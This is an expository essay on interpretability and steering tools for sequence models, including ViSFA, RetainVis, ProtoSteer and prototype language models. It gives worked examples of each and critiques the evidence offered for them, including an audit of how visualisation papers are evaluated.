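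Wang, Onishi and colleagues designed AttributionHeatmap for data scientists. ViSFA was meant for domain experts, which led to three main changes. Users had to search AttributionHeatmap's 2019 grid for the interesting heatmaps, whereas ViSFA sorts the features by a contribution score. The lines in the old time chart crossed so often that they were hard to follow, and ViSFA replaces them with a few summary charts. ViSFA also adds steps for sampling, removing noise and finding groups, so that users can compare the two classes fairly.

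### From clicks to a ranked list

ViSFA first encodes the data as numbers. If a student visits the forum 3 times on Monday and 40 times on Tuesday, ViSFA's network receives 3 and 40, whereas an encoding that records only presence would turn both days into a 1. Wang and colleagues admit that using the counts makes training harder, because the network has to find patterns in more detailed data.

The network is an LSTM with attention, which gives a weight to each event and, at a second level, to each feature within the event. The rest of the method depends on these weights, though it is disputed whether they measure importance. The user picks a range of attention with a slider, and ViSFA discards every value whose weight falls outside it. It marks discarded values as empty rather than zero, because a real zero, such as no clicks on a given day, is information, and a chart that mixed the two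 would be misleading.

ViSFA then ranks the features by what is left. It divides the values of feature f into M bins and computes

s = C × V

C = (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b_M|) / M

where |b₁| is the number of values in the first bin, and so on, and V is the variance of the values. Here is an invented example with four bins for each feature:

| Page | Daily clicks left after filtering | C | V | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
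| Forum | 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7 | 8/4 = 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Quiz | 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 8/4 = 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Glossary | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 4/4 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The forum ranks first because its values vary most. The quiz ranks above the glossary because twice as many of its values passed the attention filter.

The score is easy to compute but crude. Each value falls into exactly one bin, so C is the number of remaining values divided by M. Wang and colleagues say that C captures how different the two classes are, yet the formula contains no class labels. If both classes had the forum values 1, 3, 5 and 7, the forum would still score 10 and rank first, although forum use would not distinguish them. The variance also depends on units. If the university recorded forum use in seconds instead of minutes, V would grow by a factor of 3,600. Clicks on different pages share a unit, but drug doses and urine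 volumes do not and would need rescaling first. The ranking is best used to choose which features to inspect.

### Sampling, outliers and groups

When the user clicks on a feature, ViSFA collects that feature's sequence of values for every student, leaving gaps where attention fell outside the range. It then has to reduce perhaps 10,000 sequences per class to something that fits on a screen. If one class were much larger than the other, a chart of totals would mainly show the difference in size, so ViSFA samples the same number of sequences, S, from each.

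It chooses them by stratified sampling. The tool first measures how far apart every two sequences are:

dist(xᵢ, xⱼ) = √(Σₜ (xᵢᵗ − xⱼᵗ)²) / T

where T is the number of time steps and the sum covers only the steps at which both sequences have a value. Then it applies agglomerative clustering. Every sequence starts as its own cluster, and the tool repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, taking the distance between clusters to be the distance between their nearest members. Left alone, this would end with a single cluster after N − 1 merges. ViSFA stops when S clusters remain and draws one sequence at random from each.

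In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a class has 10,000 sequences and S is about 3,000, so the tool makes 7,000 merges, about 30% fewer than a full run. The method is meant to get every kind of sequence into the sample, including rare kinds that simple random sampling could miss. But a cluster of one student counts for as much as a cluster of fifty, so it is doubtful that the sample still represents the class. The method also scales less well than the reduction in merges suggests, because it has to compare every pair of sequences first. Ten thousand sequences make about 50 million pairs, and a million would make about 500 billion.

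ViSFA next removes outliers. It clusters the sampled sequences again, this time until they form a single cluster, and records the distance at each merge. Suppose the sample has seven students, represented for simplicity only by their total clicks of 1, 2, 3, 11, 12, 13 and 40. The first four merges join neighbours at a distance of 1. The fifth joins the two groups of three at a distance of 8, and the sixth adds the student with 40 clicks at a distance of 27. Plotted in order, these distances form a curve that bends most sharply at the fifth merge, which is called the elbow. ViSFA finds the elbow by smoothing the curve and locating its largest second derivative. It treats sequences that join only after the elbow as noise, so here it would drop the student with 40 clicks.

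How many groups do the other six form? For this ViSFA adapts an existing method, the gap statistic. For each possible number of groups k, it divides the data into k groups and adds up the squared distances from each member to its group's centre, giving a total W(k). The total nearly always shrinks as k grows, so the method compares it with the total for reference data:

Gap(k) = average of log W(k) over the reference sets − log W(k) for the sample

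The best k is the one with the largest gap. In the classic version, the reference data are random points spread over the same range as the real data. With six evenly spaced points from 1 to 13 as the reference, the example gives:

| k | W, sample | W, reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 100.8 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 4 | 23.0 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8.6 | 1.24 |

Two groups is the right answer, and the gap is largest there.

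Wang and colleagues found that the classic reference, a set of random points, works badly on sparse data. When most values are zero, the sequences lie along the edges of the space of possibilities, and random points scattered through the middle look nothing like them. ViSFA therefore builds its reference from real sequences that the sampling step left out. It draws three reference sets, each as large as the sample, and tries dividing the data into up to 15 groups.

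### What the user sees

The user does not see this arithmetic. The left of the screen shows bar charts of fixed attributes, such as age and gender, and a projection of all the sequences. The rest shows the sorted grid of heatmaps, and clicking on a cell opens the charts that compare the two classes over time.

These charts are side by side, one column per class, with the largest group at the top and very small groups combined at the bottom. Each group is a band that runs from left to right through time. A line marks the median, and the shading fades from the middle of the distribution towards the edges, so a wide pale band around a narrow dark one means that a few extreme students widen the range. Small bars above the band show how many sequences have a value at each time step. Without them, a user could mistake a band based on five students for one based on five hundred. If the user clicks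 on a cell for two features, the chart shows one above the axis and the other mirrored below it.

The user can override every automatic decision. They can drag a line along the curve of merge distances to remove more or fewer outliers, and change the number of groups with a slider. Selecting a group highlights its members in the attribute charts, so a doctor could check whether the patients in a small group with an unusual pattern are mostly elderly. These controls are useful because no setting suits all data, but they also let a user adjust the picture until it looks right.

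### The Open University students

Wang and colleagues tested ViSFA on intensive-care records and on the Open University Learning Analytics Dataset. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) describes the Open University data as covering 32,593 registrations by 28,785 students on seven distance-learning courses in the United Kingdom, with each student's daily click counts. In the ViSFA study, an event is one day, a feature is the number of clicks on one category of page, and the label is whether the student passed or failed. The study used data on 1,678 students, split roughly equally between the two classes, across 20 page categories and 285 days.

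The forum, the course contents and the quizzes ranked highest, and the glossary was among the lowest. Wang and colleagues find this reasonable because discussion helps people learn and a glossary has little to do with passing. But a page that few students open will have few values and little variance, so the formula would rank it near the bottom whatever the network had learned.

The charts over time are more informative. In the model trained on 285 days, students who passed used the course contents and the forum about three times as much as those who failed. Forum activity was highest at the start and dropped after about ten days. Passing students gradually increased their use of the course contents and then reduced it, whereas failing students' use started low and declined almost immediately. No single prediction could have revealed this difference, and a teacher can understand it without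 knowing what an LSTM is.

After day 60, the values that distinguished failing students were all zeros, so the network was apparently recognising them by their inactivity. The small bars above the charts showed that most events with high attention fell in the first 180 days, about one semester, so Wang and colleagues discarded everything after day 180 and trained a new model. In the new charts, the bands were more uniform and the two classes were easier to tell apart. Passing students used the contents and the forum about twice as much as failing ones, and the first half of the semester mattered more than the second.

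This is the best evidence in the study that a class-level summary can be useful, since something visible in the charts led to the decision to retrain. But clearer charts don't prove that the new model predicts better. A plain plot of clicks per day, which needs no neural network, might have suggested the same cut.

It is also unclear how much a teacher could do with the result. Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, point out that a warning is useful only if it comes early and uses only what is known at the time. A warning on day 14, for example, must ignore all later clicks and submissions. They tested predictions on the Open University data at weekly intervals from day 7 to day 56, and found that performance rose over time, with a marked gain around week 3. ViSFA's model reads 180 days of activity, by which time many of the failing students have long since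 stopped logging in. Its charts describe how courses went wrong but don't show which early signs would have predicted it, though someone could train the same kind of model on the first three weeks and look at the charts again.

ViSFA groups students by their actual results, not by the model's predictions. If a model were right about three students in four, the fourth would appear under a result the model had not predicted. The charts therefore show how passing and failing students behave on the days the model attends to, which is close but not identical to what the model has learned.

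Wang and colleagues warn readers not to mistake these patterns for causes. Forum use correlates with passing, but only a controlled experiment could show that it helps, and they say the same of the drug doses in their hospital data. They don't follow this advice earlier in the paper, where they write that high participation in the forum is evidently effective in achieving good results. Perhaps it is, but motivated students might both post more and pass more often, and the charts would then look the same even if the forum had no effect.

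### One pattern or several

In both datasets, Wang and colleagues repeatedly found that one group dominated each class. The gap statistic usually indicated a single group, and when they specified more groups, ViSFA only split off small ones. They think the dominant pattern is what distinguishes the classes, but they decline to conclude that recurrent networks always learn one pattern per feature.

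The method may be partly responsible, because if a class contains two groups, the leftover sequences that serve as reference data probably contain the same two, and the gap statistic then has little to detect. The intensive-care data give another reason for doubt. Later in 2020, *HypperSteer* (Wang and Ma, 2020) studied similar records with a tool that clusters the model's responses instead of the patients' data. For each patient, the tool tries a range of values for one feature at its most influential hours and runs the model on each, which produces a curve showing how the predicted risk of death changes with the value. It then groups the curves by shape and draws each group's average with a band around it.

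For a feature called "Joint Fluid", the patients who died fell into four groups. In one group, with about 26% of the patients, the predicted risk hardly changed with the feature's value. In the other three, the risk dropped steeply between 0 and 15. It rose again at higher values in two of these groups, at different rates, and declined overall in the third. So a model can respond to the same feature in several ways within one class, which a summary of the patients' values alone would not show.

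HypperSteer also shows how easily such curves can be misread as advice. Wang and Ma multiply 74%, the share of patients in the three responsive groups, by 95%, and conclude that keeping the value between 0 and 15 gives a chance of around 70% of turning a death into a survival "under the guidance of the RNN model". But the 95% is the confidence level of the band around each average curve, so the product isn't a meaningful probability. Joint fluid is also a laboratory category in these data, and changing a recorded test result doesn't change a patient's condition. Wang and Ma measured how the model's output changes when someone edits its input, which is better evidence about the model than ViSFA's charts provide, but no better evidence about treatment.

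A more basic objection is that the same event can mean different things in different sequences. A week without clicks is alarming in a student who has submitted nothing but harmless in one who has finished early. *CoLaX* (2026) raises this objection to explanations built from typical patterns, which tend to assume that a pattern contributes equally wherever it occurs. Its method adjusts the patterns to the surrounding sequence before scoring each segment's effect on the classifier. If the objection is right, experts need to see a pattern in its context, most of which is lost when a class is averaged. Dividing the class into groups restores some of that context, provided the groups reflect real differences between the sequences.

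### Class summaries since ViSFA

Most explanations of time-series models still concern single predictions. Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues (2026) criticise this in *L2GTX*, much as ViSFA's designers did six years earlier, and propose a method that needs no attention weights and works with any classifier. For each series in a sample, the method makes many altered copies, runs the model on them, and describes each copy by its rises, falls, peaks and troughs. It then fits a simple weighted sum of these events to the model's outputs, which gives each kind of event an importance score. Finally, it merges similar events from different series, selects a few series that together cover the most important events, and reports when these events typically start and how long they last.

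Because the scores come from running the model on altered inputs, they reflect its behaviour more directly than attention weights do. However, the final summary consists of averages, which can hide differences between series. If half the series peak at step 20 and half at step 80, and the merging step puts both in one group, the summary will report a peak at step 50, give or take 30. Mekonnen and colleagues found that faithfulness on six benchmark datasets stayed stable however much they merged. But they measured how well the weighted sums fitted the model for individual series, which doesn't test whether merging distorted the summary.

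*INSHAPE* (2026) finds the short stretches of each series that help the model classify it, and clusters them into a common set of typical shapes. To test whether these shapes have lost anything important, it replaces each original stretch with the nearest typical shape, hides the rest of the series, and checks whether the model still classifies it correctly. ViSFA could have tested its group medians similarly by feeding them back into the network to see whether it assigned them to the right class.

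*INSHAPE* also counts how often each typical shape occurs in each class. In one dataset, two classes contained nearly the same shapes and differed mainly in how often each shape occurred. An explanation of a single series could show which shapes it contained, but a reader would need counts for both classes to see this difference.

Experts sometimes want to compare groups other than the model's classes. In *L-VISP*, Floricel, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool for predicting the symptoms of head and neck cancer patients a year after treatment, using data from 937 people. They divided the patients by symptom severity into mild (27%), medium (48%) and severe (25%) groups, and plotted each group's predicted symptoms against the real ones. The network's predictions were slightly too low for the severe group and too high for the mild one. These errors would partly cancel out in an average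 over all patients. A user can also define a group directly, such as men with moderate taste problems, and compare it with all the other patients.

The cancer specialist on the team had no interest in how the network worked and wanted to see its predictions for groups of patients already familiar to them. This is one person's preference, but it fits the idea that domain experts think in terms of populations. The data modellers wanted to know what the predictions depended on, so L-VISP shows them the importance of each symptom at each earlier date, averaged over patients. Floricel and colleagues had to train nine networks, one per symptom, to produce these importance scores, in addition to the network that makes the predictions. The design of the nine networks generates the scores as they run.

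## The case for building explanations into the model

L-VISP's importance scores come from nine networks, and its predictions come from a tenth. A doctor who reads the scores therefore learns how the nine work, not how the tenth predicts her patient's symptoms. DeepSeer's diagram can also differ from the network it is meant to explain. On one of DeepSeer's three tasks, the two disagreed on about 15% of the test texts, so the diagram explained predictions that the network had not made.

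Some designers conclude that a separate explanation can always misdescribe the model, so the model itself should predict through parts an expert can read. These parts are contribution scores for medical codes in RETAIN and its successors, and stored examples in prototype networks. A chart of them shows terms of the calculation that produced the prediction, and the expert can edit them to change what the model predicts.

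Restricting a model in this way need not make its predictions less accurate, at least for heart failure. Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on 18 months of medical records from 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not. It reached an AUROC of 0.8705, compared with 0.8706 for an ordinary recurrent network and 0.79 for logistic regression.

### Scores that add up to the prediction

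Choi and colleagues hoped to build an interactive tool for RETAIN. *RetainVis* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2018) presented one, built around a modified model called RetainEX. The model's input is a series of visits, each a list of 1,400 zeros and ones that records which diagnoses, treatments and drugs appeared.

RetainEX has a vector u for every code, and the vector v for a visit is the sum of the vectors of its codes. As in RETAIN, two recurrent networks produce attention at two levels: αₜ is a single number for visit t, and βₜ is a vector that scales each component of vₜ separately. The model combines them with a trained vector w:

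s = w · (α₁ β₁ ⊙ v₁ + α₂ β₂ ⊙ v₂ + …)

risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Because each v is a sum over codes, and the rest of the first line is only multiplication and addition, s splits into one term for each code at each visit:

s(t, c) = αₜ w · (βₜ ⊙ u_c)

This term is the contribution score that RetainVis displays. In an invented example, a patient has two visits and each vector has two components. Let w = (1, 2). The first visit has α₁ = 0.25 and β₁ = (0.8, 0.2), and the second has α₂ = 0.75 and β₂ = (0.4, 0.6).

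| Visit | Code | u | w · (β ⊙ u) | Contribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hypertension | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Head injury | (−2, 1) | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| 2 | Hypertension | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Aspirin | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The scores add up to 2.0, which is exactly s, and the second formula converts that to a risk of 0.88. The scores therefore account for the whole prediction, which none of the post-hoc methods in the earlier sections could guarantee.

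The scores are not probabilities, though, and how much a score changes the risk depends on the patient's total. Subtracting aspirin's 0.3 would lower this patient's risk from 0.88 to 0.85, but for a patient whose scores add up to only 0.3, it would lower the risk from 0.57 to 0.50. Deleting aspirin from the record would have a different effect, because it would also change the attention weights.

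Those networks are also the only part of the model that accounts for the order of visits. Choi and colleagues showed this with a patient who had skin problems for some time, then heart problems, and then a diagnosis of heart failure. RETAIN predicted a risk of 25%, but only 9% when they fed it the same visits in reverse. The codes and their vectors were the same, so the whole difference came from the attention weights. A chart of contribution scores can show that hypertension counted three times as much at the second visit as at the first, as it does in the table, but not why, because two ordinary recurrent networks computed the weights.

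### What RetainEX changed

Kwon and colleagues made three changes to RETAIN. They gave the attention networks the time since the previous visit, let them read the record in both directions instead of only backwards, and used separate vectors for attention and for the sum. They tested the result on Korean insurance records, with a GRU, a recurrent network with fewer gates than an LSTM, as the baseline. Each model read the first six months of a year and predicted which patients would receive a first diagnosis of heart failure, or of cataract, later that year. Each patient with the disease had ten controls of the same sex and age group with a similar number of visits. The heart-failure data covered 63,030 people.

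| Model | AUROC, heart failure | AUROC, cataract |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.906 | 0.953 |
| RETAIN | 0.905 | 0.959 |
| RetainEX without visit times | 0.946 | 0.975 |
| RetainEX | 0.954 | 0.975 |

The readable model was the most accurate of the four. Kwon and colleagues credit the separate vectors with the improvement from 0.905 to 0.946. But that version of RetainEX also read the record in both directions, which RETAIN did not, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. The visit times account for the final gain of 0.008.

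The RetainVis screen starts with a projection of all the patients. For each patient, the tool adds up the contribution scores of each code over all visits, which gives a list of 1,400 numbers, and places patients with similar lists close together. Two patients with quite different records can therefore be neighbours if the model assigns them risk for the same reasons. An analyst can draw a loop around a group and see its average scores over time, or open one patient and follow how the predicted risk changed from visit to visit. She can also run what-if edits, such as adding a drug or moving a visit to another date. (Two medical experts found all this too much for a working clinician, and wanted a tool that pointed out a few things worth discussing.)

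### Steering by changing a score

RetainEX has two separate vectors per code, which let an expert change the model itself. In RETAIN, a single vector per code goes into the sum and also feeds the networks that compute attention. If a doctor thought hypertension deserved a higher score and the tool adjusted its vector, the attention on every visit would shift too. Steering in RetainEX alters only the vector that goes into the sum.

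The doctor selects scores to raise or lower, and RetainVis retrains the model to reduce

L = e^(−s₊ + s₋)

where s₊ is the total of the scores she wants higher and s₋ the total of those she wants lower. It takes 10 to 20 small steps, in less than a second. In the invented example, suppose she asks for more weight on hypertension at the second visit. The steps might move its vector from (2, 1) to (2.2, 1.6). The score she selected rises from 1.5 to 2.1, and the patient's risk from 0.88 to 0.94. The score for hypertension at the first visit rises as well, from 0.5 to 0.6, because both visits use the same vector. So does every other patient with hypertension, and their predictions can all change.

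The formula for L does not include patient outcomes, so L keeps falling as the score rises, whether or not the patient fell ill. Only the limit on the number of steps stops the change. Evidence that steering improves the model therefore has to come from elsewhere, and Kwon and colleagues offer two results.

In the first example, a fictitious analyst, Jane, looks for patients the model missed. One patient developed heart failure despite a predicted risk of only 0.076. The patient's record included the usual warning signs, but also serious injuries in May and painkillers afterwards. Jane deletes the injuries and the related drugs, moves the later visits closer together, and asks for higher scores for hypertension, bilirubin, aspirin and ischaemic heart disease. The predicted risk rises to 0.600.

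Jane made all these changes before looking at the new prediction, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from steering. Deleting the injuries may have caused most of it. That suggests the model treats injuries as a sign of lower risk, but the edited record describes a patient who does not exist. Jane also knew the outcome before she started, and she could have raised the predicted risk of a healthy patient just as easily.

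For the second result, medical experts picked out codes to which the model had given too much or too little weight in two misclassified patients, one with the disease and one without. After the model was retrained on their corrections, the mean predicted risk on test data rose from 0.812 to 0.814, which Kwon and colleagues describe as an improvement in overall performance. But mean risk does not measure accuracy, and it would also rise if the model predicted higher risk for everyone. The figure is also odd because one patient in eleven had the disease, so predictions that were right on average would have a mean of about 0.09. Perhaps 0.812 is the mean for patients who developed the disease. A rise would then be an improvement, provided the controls' predicted risks had not risen too. The AUROC before and after retraining would have been far more useful.

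### Predicting from examples

A doctor may find it easier to compare a patient with earlier patients than to think about 1,400 codes. ProSeNet, a prototype network from 2019, predicts in this way, by comparing each new case with a small set of learned prototypes. *ProtoSteer* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2020) later added an interface for editing those prototypes.

A recurrent network, the encoder, first turns the input sequence into a vector. ProSeNet measures the distance d from this vector to each prototype's vector and converts it to a similarity:

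a = exp(−d²)

Similarity falls from 1 for an identical vector to 0.37 at d = 1 and 0.02 at d = 2. Each prototype also has a weight for each class. The model multiplies similarities by weights, adds the results for each class, and converts the totals to probabilities the same way attention scores become attention weights.

Suppose the input is the restaurant review "The pasta was good but we waited an hour", and the model has three prototypes. The numbers are invented.

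| Prototype | d² | Similarity | Weight | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good food but slow service | 0.2 | 0.82 | 3, negative | 2.5 to negative |
| We waited forever for a table | 0.7 | 0.50 | 2, negative | 1.0 to negative |
| Great food and friendly staff | 1.5 | 0.22 | 3, positive | 0.7 to positive |

The totals are 3.5 for negative and 0.7 for positive, which gives a 94% probability that the review is negative. A reader can follow the argument that the review is negative mainly because it resembles one that praised the food and complained about the service.

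ProSeNet allows no negative weights, so similarity to a prototype can only add to a class's score. Negative weights would make its explanations harder to follow. A review might then be classified as negative partly because it was unlike a prototype, or because its similarity to a positive prototype lowered another class's score.

Training adjusts the prototype vectors freely, so a prototype need not correspond to any sequence. Every few rounds, ProSeNet's training procedure therefore moves each prototype to the vector of the closest training sequence. This step is called projection (unrelated to the two-dimensional maps of that name), and it ensures that the example on the screen is the one the model uses for comparison. Training also pushes prototypes away from each other, so that they don't all represent the same kind of sequence, and keeps the number of prototypes involved in a prediction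 small.

Real reviews and fault logs can be too long to take in at a glance, so ProSeNet also shortens them. A sequence of 30 events has about a billion possible shortened versions, too many to try, so ProSeNet uses beam search, which keeps only a handful of candidates at a time. The search starts from the sequences closest to the prototype, tries removing events from each, keeps the few shortened versions whose vectors are still closest, and repeats. A 60-word complaint might shrink to "Good food but slow service." The short version is readable, but no customer wrote it, and the words that keep its vector close to the prototype may not be the ones a person would have kept.

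In its designers' tests, ProSeNet was about as accurate as LSTMs without prototypes. Like RETAIN, it has a readable last step without a clear loss of accuracy.

### Editing the examples: ProtoSteer

ProtoSteer lets experts correct the prototypes without a developer. It lists one prototype per row, shown as a strip of events. Each row also shows the prototype's weights for the classes and a bar that summarises the model's decisions on the sequences closest to that prototype, with errors marked. Experts can sort by accuracy to bring the least accurate prototypes to the top, or by similarity to put near-duplicates next to each other.

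Suppose a mechanic is reviewing a model that predicts engine faults. One prototype is a string of low-battery warnings, and the bar beside it shows many errors. She can delete the prototype, revise it by removing events she considers irrelevant, or add a new one by searching the stored logs for a pattern she knows from the workshop. The exact search scores each log by the fraction of the queried events it contains in the same order. If she enters four fault codes and a log has three of them in order, even with others in between, it scores 0.75. A looser search compares the encoder's vectors, so it can find logs with different codes that the model represents similarly.

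The model then trains further with the edited prototypes, and the tool shows which sequences have moved from one prototype to another. An editing history lets the mechanic undo a bad change. Editing prototypes is safer than steering in RetainEX because the mechanic chooses what the model compares new logs with, but the model still learns from the recorded outcomes how much each comparison should count.

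Ming and colleagues tested ProtoSteer on text reviews and vehicle fault logs, using case studies and interviews with experts. The experts' edits produced models with more concise prototypes and similar accuracy. This supports the claim that people can simplify such a model without making it much less accurate, but it does not show that their knowledge improves the predictions.

Later work looks for more dependable ways to edit. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) say that users can easily spot a flaw in a prototype model, but that fixing it takes slow retraining that may not work. Their method, Proto-RSet, draws on a Rashomon set, a collection of models that are about equally accurate. When a user rejects a prototype, Proto-RSet finds a model in the set that doesn't use it, in real time and with a guarantee that the result meets the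 user's demand. Donnelly and colleagues used it to remove an artificial bias from a bird classifier and to debug a skin cancer classifier. Both classifiers work on images, and a version of Proto-RSet for sequences would suit ProtoSteer well.

Experts' time is also limited. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes models that predict through named concepts, which a user can correct one by one. Some store each correction and reuse it in later predictions, while others request corrections only for concepts whose predictions are uncertain. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) instead has clinicians correct the training data, where they can often recognise biases and gaps in patients' records. This approach might help with Jane's injured patient if the problem was that the data included few such patients.

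### Similar in what way?

The main objection to prototype networks is that they don't explain why two texts count as similar. The review about the pasta scored 0.82 against "Good food but slow service". The encoder may have recognised a complaint about waiting, or it may have reacted to two short clauses joined by "but", in which case "The room was small but we loved it" might score nearly as high. Users can't tell which from the score, a single number computed from two vectors that nobody can read. ProtoSteer includes a projection of the encoder's hidden states so that users can look for the moments when they change sharply. This is a return to the first approach in this debate, inspecting a trained model's internals, which prototype networks were meant to make unnecessary.

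The objection also limits steering. An expert can replace the examples, but she can't tell the model what should count as a resemblance.

One reply is to measure human agreement for each model, which *ProtoSSL* (2026) argues is necessary because agreement cannot be taken for granted. Its prototypes are stretches of ECG, the trace of the heart's electrical activity. Seven final-year medical students, who did not know which model had produced what, judged whether each prototype was a good example of the diagnosis and whether it convincingly matched a new patient's ECG. The results suggested that the prototypes that best separate the diagnoses are not necessarily the ones people prefer. ProtoSSL first learns recurring shapes without using diagnoses and connects them to diagnoses afterwards, which can make the matches more convincing. But a match can convince a student for reasons unrelated to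 how the encoder produced it, so the study tests whether the explanations are plausible, but not whether they are faithful to the model.

Comparing smaller pieces of text helps somewhat, because a reader has much less to consider when comparing two sentences than two whole reviews. ProtoryNet, introduced by Hong, Wang and Baek (2020), finds the closest prototype for each sentence of a text and passes the series of similarities to a recurrent network. The reader can also see how the text progresses, for example from praise to complaint. However, a neural network still computes the sentence similarities, and a second one interprets their order.

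A more radical answer is to put prototypes throughout the model, so that less of it stays hidden. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi et al., 2026) replaces the attention in every layer of a language model with 32 channels, each with its own prototype. Information passes between words through these channels rather than directly. A word writes mostly to the channels whose prototypes it resembles, and later words read from channels in the same way. Unrelated topics would blur together in a single channel, so training pushes the channels to specialise. Some came to represent concepts that a person could name, such as "woman".

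These prototypes are trained vectors with no example sequence attached, so somebody still has to work out what each one means. Every layer also keeps an ordinary feed-forward block between the channels. Making this model readable did worsen its predictions. The larger version had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 29.5, against 25.8 for a comparable standard transformer. Yordanov and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as others refine the design.

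### Prototypes in larger language models

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, scaled the idea up to 1.6 billion parameters by changing only the last step. In their model, PRISM, an ordinary transformer produces a hidden state for each position in the text. PRISM compares this state with 16,384 prototypes and keeps the closest 32. Each prototype has a fixed list of words that it makes more or less likely. To score each possible next word, PRISM adds up the contributions of the 32 prototypes, much as RetainEX adds up codes, and then adds a residual for whatever the prototypes fail to capture.

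In one example, a small version of the model trained on children's stories had to continue a sentence about fixing a broken thing "with a little". One active prototype stood for the idiom and favoured "bit". Another favoured "love", "care" and "creativity", and the training passages closest to it were about those things.

A model could send everything important through the residual, leaving the prototypes with little effect on its predictions. Ley and colleagues checked for this by removing each part of the small model in turn. Its prediction error, normally 1.25, rose by 0.64 without the residual and by 8.08 without the prototypes. The prototypes therefore contribute much more to the model's accuracy, though the residual's contribution is not negligible.

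They also produced the best evidence so far that it matters when the explanation is added. In one experiment, they added prototypes to a finished model and then trained the prototypes. These provided at most 72% of the support for the correct next word, compared with 94% in a model trained with prototypes from the start, and they lay much further from any real text. Prediction error was nearly the same in both models. In another experiment, they left out the part of the training that pulls prototypes towards real text. The error again hardly changed, but in a sentence about a birthday cake the most influential prototype favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child". With that part included, it favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter". A network can evidently predict about equally well whether or not its parts are legible, so training for accuracy alone does not favour legible parts.

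Whether PRISM was less accurate than a standard model depended on the training data. With one collection of web text, the 1.6-billion-parameter PRISM averaged 48.95% on seven benchmarks, and a standard model with the same training averaged 48.89%. With another collection, PRISM scored 47.3% and the standard model scored 49.7%. PRISM needed five times as much text to catch up.

PRISM does not overcome the objection about similarity. Its prototypes are used only after forty-eight ordinary transformer layers have produced the hidden state. PRISM also drops ProSeNet's projection step, so each prototype is the centre of a cluster of passages rather than an actual passage. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 named the clusters, and its names can be wrong in the same ways as machine-written descriptions of autoencoder features.

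PRISM's steering was tested better than RetainVis's. Ley and colleagues froze the model, fitted a small correction that turns active prototypes up or down, and measured accuracy on held-out questions. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.7 points across four multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 0.3 points for the same procedure with a sparse autoencoder. More than half of the average gain came from a single benchmark of easy science questions, and yes/no questions showed no consistent benefit. An algorithm with access to the right answers chose the corrections, so the experiment shows that adjusting prototypes can improve accuracy, but not that a domain expert would know which ones to adjust.

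## The case for independent tests of visual tools

The DeepSeer and RetainVis teams demonstrated their tools with invented analysts, Alice and Jane, and could choose which mistakes the two would find. Other teams watch a real expert use the tool and report what the expert discovers. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) argues that either kind of case study is only an existence proof, showing that the tool seemed useful at least once. To show that a tool improves people's work on average, researchers would have to study many more cases and compare them with what experts do without the tool.

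A visual tool can produce good examples even if it doesn't help on average. Suppose a tool leads analysts to a better model in one attempt out of ten, to a model that is worse by the same amount in another, and makes no difference in the other eight. Its average benefit is zero, but a designer who tries it on thirty problems will still find about three good examples, and papers usually present between one and three.

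### An audit of 52 papers

Subramonyam and Hullman examined the evidence supporting published tools. They started with 259 papers published between 2010 and 2020, drawn from an earlier survey, and added 155 from a keyword search of the same journals and conferences for 2020 to 2022. They kept a paper only if it presented an interactive visualisation, explained how people could use it to change some part of a machine-learning system, stated its design goals and included some form of evaluation. Of the 76 papers that remained, they analysed 52, including LSTMVis, RetainVis and ProtoSteer.

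Both researchers first read the same five papers and agreed on what to record from each, such as who the experts were, what they discovered, what they needed to know beforehand and what they did as a result. They then divided up the 52 papers and spent two to three hours on each.

| What the paper contains | Papers (of 52) |
|---|---|
| Case-study reasoning | 52 |
| Users' opinions of the tool | 34 |
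| An action that somebody carried out | 27 |
| The effect of an action, described or measured | 19 |
| An action taken by an expert | 15 |
| Measurements of users' performance | 8 |
| Both machine-learning and domain experts | 5 |

Twenty-seven papers reported a completed action, but in 12 of them only the authors had acted, in demonstrations they had designed. Fifteen other papers described only something a user could do next, and 10 described no action.

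So 33 papers offer no concrete evidence that the tool made a difference to a model. Most of the other 19 report a change in accuracy or error. A before-and-after comparison can show that an expert's change helped, but the expert might have thought of the same change from an ordinary table of errors. The comparison can also use the wrong measure, as the test of steering in RetainVis did with mean predicted risk.

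The audit has weaknesses. A single person coded most of the papers, and Subramonyam and Hullman don't explain how they chose 52 from the 76. They also left out papers about how people use finished models and whether they trust them, so their counts are weaker evidence about tools that explain a prediction to a doctor. But every paper they kept claimed that people could improve a machine-learning system with the tool, which makes the missing evidence harder to excuse.

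Other reviewers have found similar practices. *A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2021) examined 71 evaluations of interactive systems. The median evaluation had six participants, 65% gathered only qualitative feedback such as interviews and comments, and just two followed users over a long period. These systems were better tested than those the survey left out. Papers were most often excluded because they offered only the authors' own use cases, or case studies that ignored the human side of the expert's work. Visualisation for the humanities has the same problem. In *Chasing Meaning and/or Insight?* (2026), a survey of that field, evaluations in which authors walk the reader through their own tool received the lowest quality scores of any type.

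### The same experts and the same data

Several of the teams in the 2023 audit asked a few experts what a tool should do, built it, and then asked the same experts whether it was good. This resembles testing a model on its training data. A cardiologist who requested a chart of drug doses will probably find it useful, but her approval is weak evidence that other cardiologists would. In three papers, the authors themselves served as experts when the team worked out its requirements.

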